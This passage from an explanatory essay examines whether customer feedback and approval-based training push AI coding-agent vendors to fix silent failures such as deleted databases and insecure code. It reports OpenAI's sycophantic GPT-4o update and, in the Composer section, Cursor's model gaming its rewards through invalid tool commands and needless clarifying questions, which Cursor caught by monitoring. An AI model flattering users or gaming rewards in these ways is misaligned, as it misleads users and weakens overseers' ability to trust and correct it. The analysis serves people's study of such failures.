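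Neither the growth nor the slowdown shows how customers responded to the failures. The whole market was growing extremely fast. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) estimates that the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026. Cognition (2026) reports that its own passed $1 billion in September, less than two years after its agent Devin became generally available. In such a market, a company can lose many customers over a failure and still grow. A company that starts with 100,000 customers, loses 20,000 and gains 300,000 ends with 380,000, and its revenue nearly quadruples.

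Lovable's slowdown could reflect competition from general coding agents, price changes, or the difficulty of growing quickly from a larger base. It came more than a year after the 2025 scan, although security companies had published further findings about exposed applications in the meantime. Lovable's revenue comes from both large companies and people building a site for a weekend, and most of these customers probably never heard about either failure.

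Vendors could get better evidence by checking whether customers whose data an agent had damaged cancelled more often over the next six months than similar customers whose data was intact. Only vendors have the records to do this, and even they would miss the customers who never noticed the damage.

### Training on users' approval

A vendor can also learn from customers' reactions without waiting for a complaint. In reinforcement learning, the vendor scores what a model does and adjusts the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. If the score includes users' approval, training favours whatever users approve of.

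In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the reward that kept flattery in check. Before the release, some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the reaction of users who had tried it and seemed to like it.

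Cursor now trains its coding model, Composer, on the reactions of people using it for real work. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe the process in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Cursor collects reactions to the current version, turns them into rewards, adjusts the model, tests it for unexpected faults and releases it, all in about five hours. In a trial that compared versions of Composer 1.5, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

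Both are sensible measures for people who can judge code. But a non-expert may keep an edit either because it is good or because she doesn't know it is bad. Suppose one version of the waiting list works but leaves the table open to strangers, while another protects the table but has a small mistake that hides the list from one school. The teacher keeps the first version and complains about the second, so a reward based on her reactions favours the insecure version.

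The size of the problem depends on who the users are. Suppose, again with invented rates, that programmers remove an insecure edit 80% of the time and non-experts remove it 5% of the time. A user base that is 90% programmers will remove about 73% of such edits. If only 20% are programmers, the figure falls to 20%, and most insecure edits will count as successes. Jackson and colleagues do not break their results down by skill or report whether hidden faults became more or less common.

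They do report two ways Composer exploited its rewards. At first, Cursor discarded examples in which the model sent one of its tools an invalid command. Composer began issuing invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid a bad score. Cursor fixed this by counting those commands as failures. Later, Composer put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed through its own monitoring that the model was editing less and less, and changed the reward.

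Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to fool than a benchmark, so each attempted exploit "essentially becomes a bug report". That is fair for exploits that make the tool visibly less useful, as both of these did. Code that works but lacks access rules would satisfy a non-expert and would not show up as a drop in editing.

The second fix also has a trade-off for the teacher. A reward that discourages unnecessary questions could also discourage the agent from asking which bookings she means, and she is safer when it asks. Cursor says it wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but the reward has to discourage excuses without discouraging those questions.

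Vendors may get better at predicting such effects. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. A vendor might use it to check whether rewarding approval also makes an agent more likely to claim unfinished work is done.

### What vendors can learn from non-experts anyway

Non-experts are good at exposing dangerous defaults because they accept whatever the screen suggests. An experienced administrator who distrusts a broad token picks a narrower one, nothing goes wrong, and the hosting company never hears about the problem. The Railway customer who mixed up two kinds of token showed the company that its design was confusing. A safer default then protects everyone who uses it, including people who would never have noticed the damage.

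Hosting companies also have to answer the resulting support requests. Suppose a customer pays $20 a month and recovering a deleted database takes an employee five hours at $50 an hour. That $250 is more than the customer pays in a year. Delaying permanent deletion so customers can undo it themselves would soon pay for itself, even if none of them threatened to leave. The incentive is weaker when the host charges for help, as Amazon did when Alexey Grigorev bought a support plan to get his database back. It is also weaker for silent failures, which don't generate support requests until somebody discovers them.

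The optimists' best argument is that vendors don't need users to notice failures. Anthropic already has a model grade the harm in some real sessions. In the example with 1,000 failures, a grader that recognised half of each kind would find 500, of which 400 would be silent. Those 500 failures are almost nine times as many as customers reported, and they include the same share of silent failures as the full 1,000.

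Real graders would do worse on some silent failures, because a transcript contains only what happened during the session. It may show that the agent skipped a folder while making a backup, but not that the backup stopped working a month later. The hosting company can more easily discover that. It can also check every table in every customer's database for missing access rules, and Supabase's advisor already reports such missing rules.

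Outsiders also find some silent failures. A competitor's employee scanned Lovable's applications, and Wiz found Moltbook's open database. Both had commercial reasons to look. This kind of competition works well for finding exposed data, which outsiders can detect from a browser, but not for problems with backups or deleted payment records, which they can't see.

Expert buyers may protect novices as well. In September, *'Now you can have an agent navigate it'* (Constantin, 2026) reported co-founder Fabian Hedin's claim that two-thirds of the Fortune 500 use Lovable. If those companies' security teams demand safer defaults, the swimming teacher may get them too without asking, provided the vendor includes them in its ordinary plans and not only its corporate ones. But Constantin adds that staff often found Lovable themselves, so some security teams may not have examined it before people started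 using it.

Some vendors now sell checks as products. Lalkaka's *Bots for the last mile* describes two bots that Cursor released in September 2026. One follows a change into production, flags anything that gets worse and acts to restore a healthy state. The other finds and fixes security problems in the code. A vendor that can sell such bots has a reason to look for silent failures, though a non-expert will have as much trouble judging the bot as judging the agent.

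These arguments are strong for dangerous defaults and exposed data, because a vendor or researcher can find these problems without the customer's help. They are weaker for damage that takes knowledge of the business to recognize. A grader can see that an agent deleted forty bookings, but only the teacher knows that twenty of them were real children's badge tests.

### What prompted four vendors to change

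The changes at Railway, Replit, Prisma and Anthropic show what vendors have learned in practice.

| Change | What prompted it | How it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Railway delays deletions made through its API | Crane's public account of the PocketOS deletion | The customer has 48 hours to undo the damage |
| Replit separates development and production databases and improves its rollback | Lemkin's public posts | The agent can reach less, and the customer can recover more easily |
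| Prisma 8 removes the shadow database and the reset command | Prisma's own redesign, announced almost five months before the July 2026 deletion | The agent has fewer destructive commands to run |
| Anthropic makes auto mode the default in Claude Code | Its own data on how users handled permission prompts, and an experiment with paid testers | A second model blocks many dangerous actions |

Only two of the four changes, those at Railway and Replit, began with public complaints from customers who had noticed damage and blamed a product for it. Anthropic acted on data about users who mostly weren't complaining about safety, and Prisma acted on what its developers already knew about their software. Customers' behaviour therefore influenced at least three of the changes.

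The four changes limit what the agent can reach, stop some of its actions or make the results easier to reverse. None of them made the agent's model less prone to destructive actions. Railway and Prisma had little choice, since neither makes the models its customers use. Anthropic does, and it may well have trained later models to behave better, but auto mode works by checking the agent's actions.

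In the clearest example here of a vendor changing a model's behaviour, Cursor corrected its rewards as a result of its own monitoring of how Composer worked.

For a non-expert, limiting the damage may be the better change. A hosting company can add a 48-hour delay to deletions within days, and the delay works whichever model she uses, even if the agent misunderstands her. She can also test it by deleting and restoring a trial volume, whereas she has no way to confirm that a new model is more careful than the old one. But the delay protects her only at Railway. If she moves to a host that deletes volumes immediately, the same command from the same agent could destroy her data.
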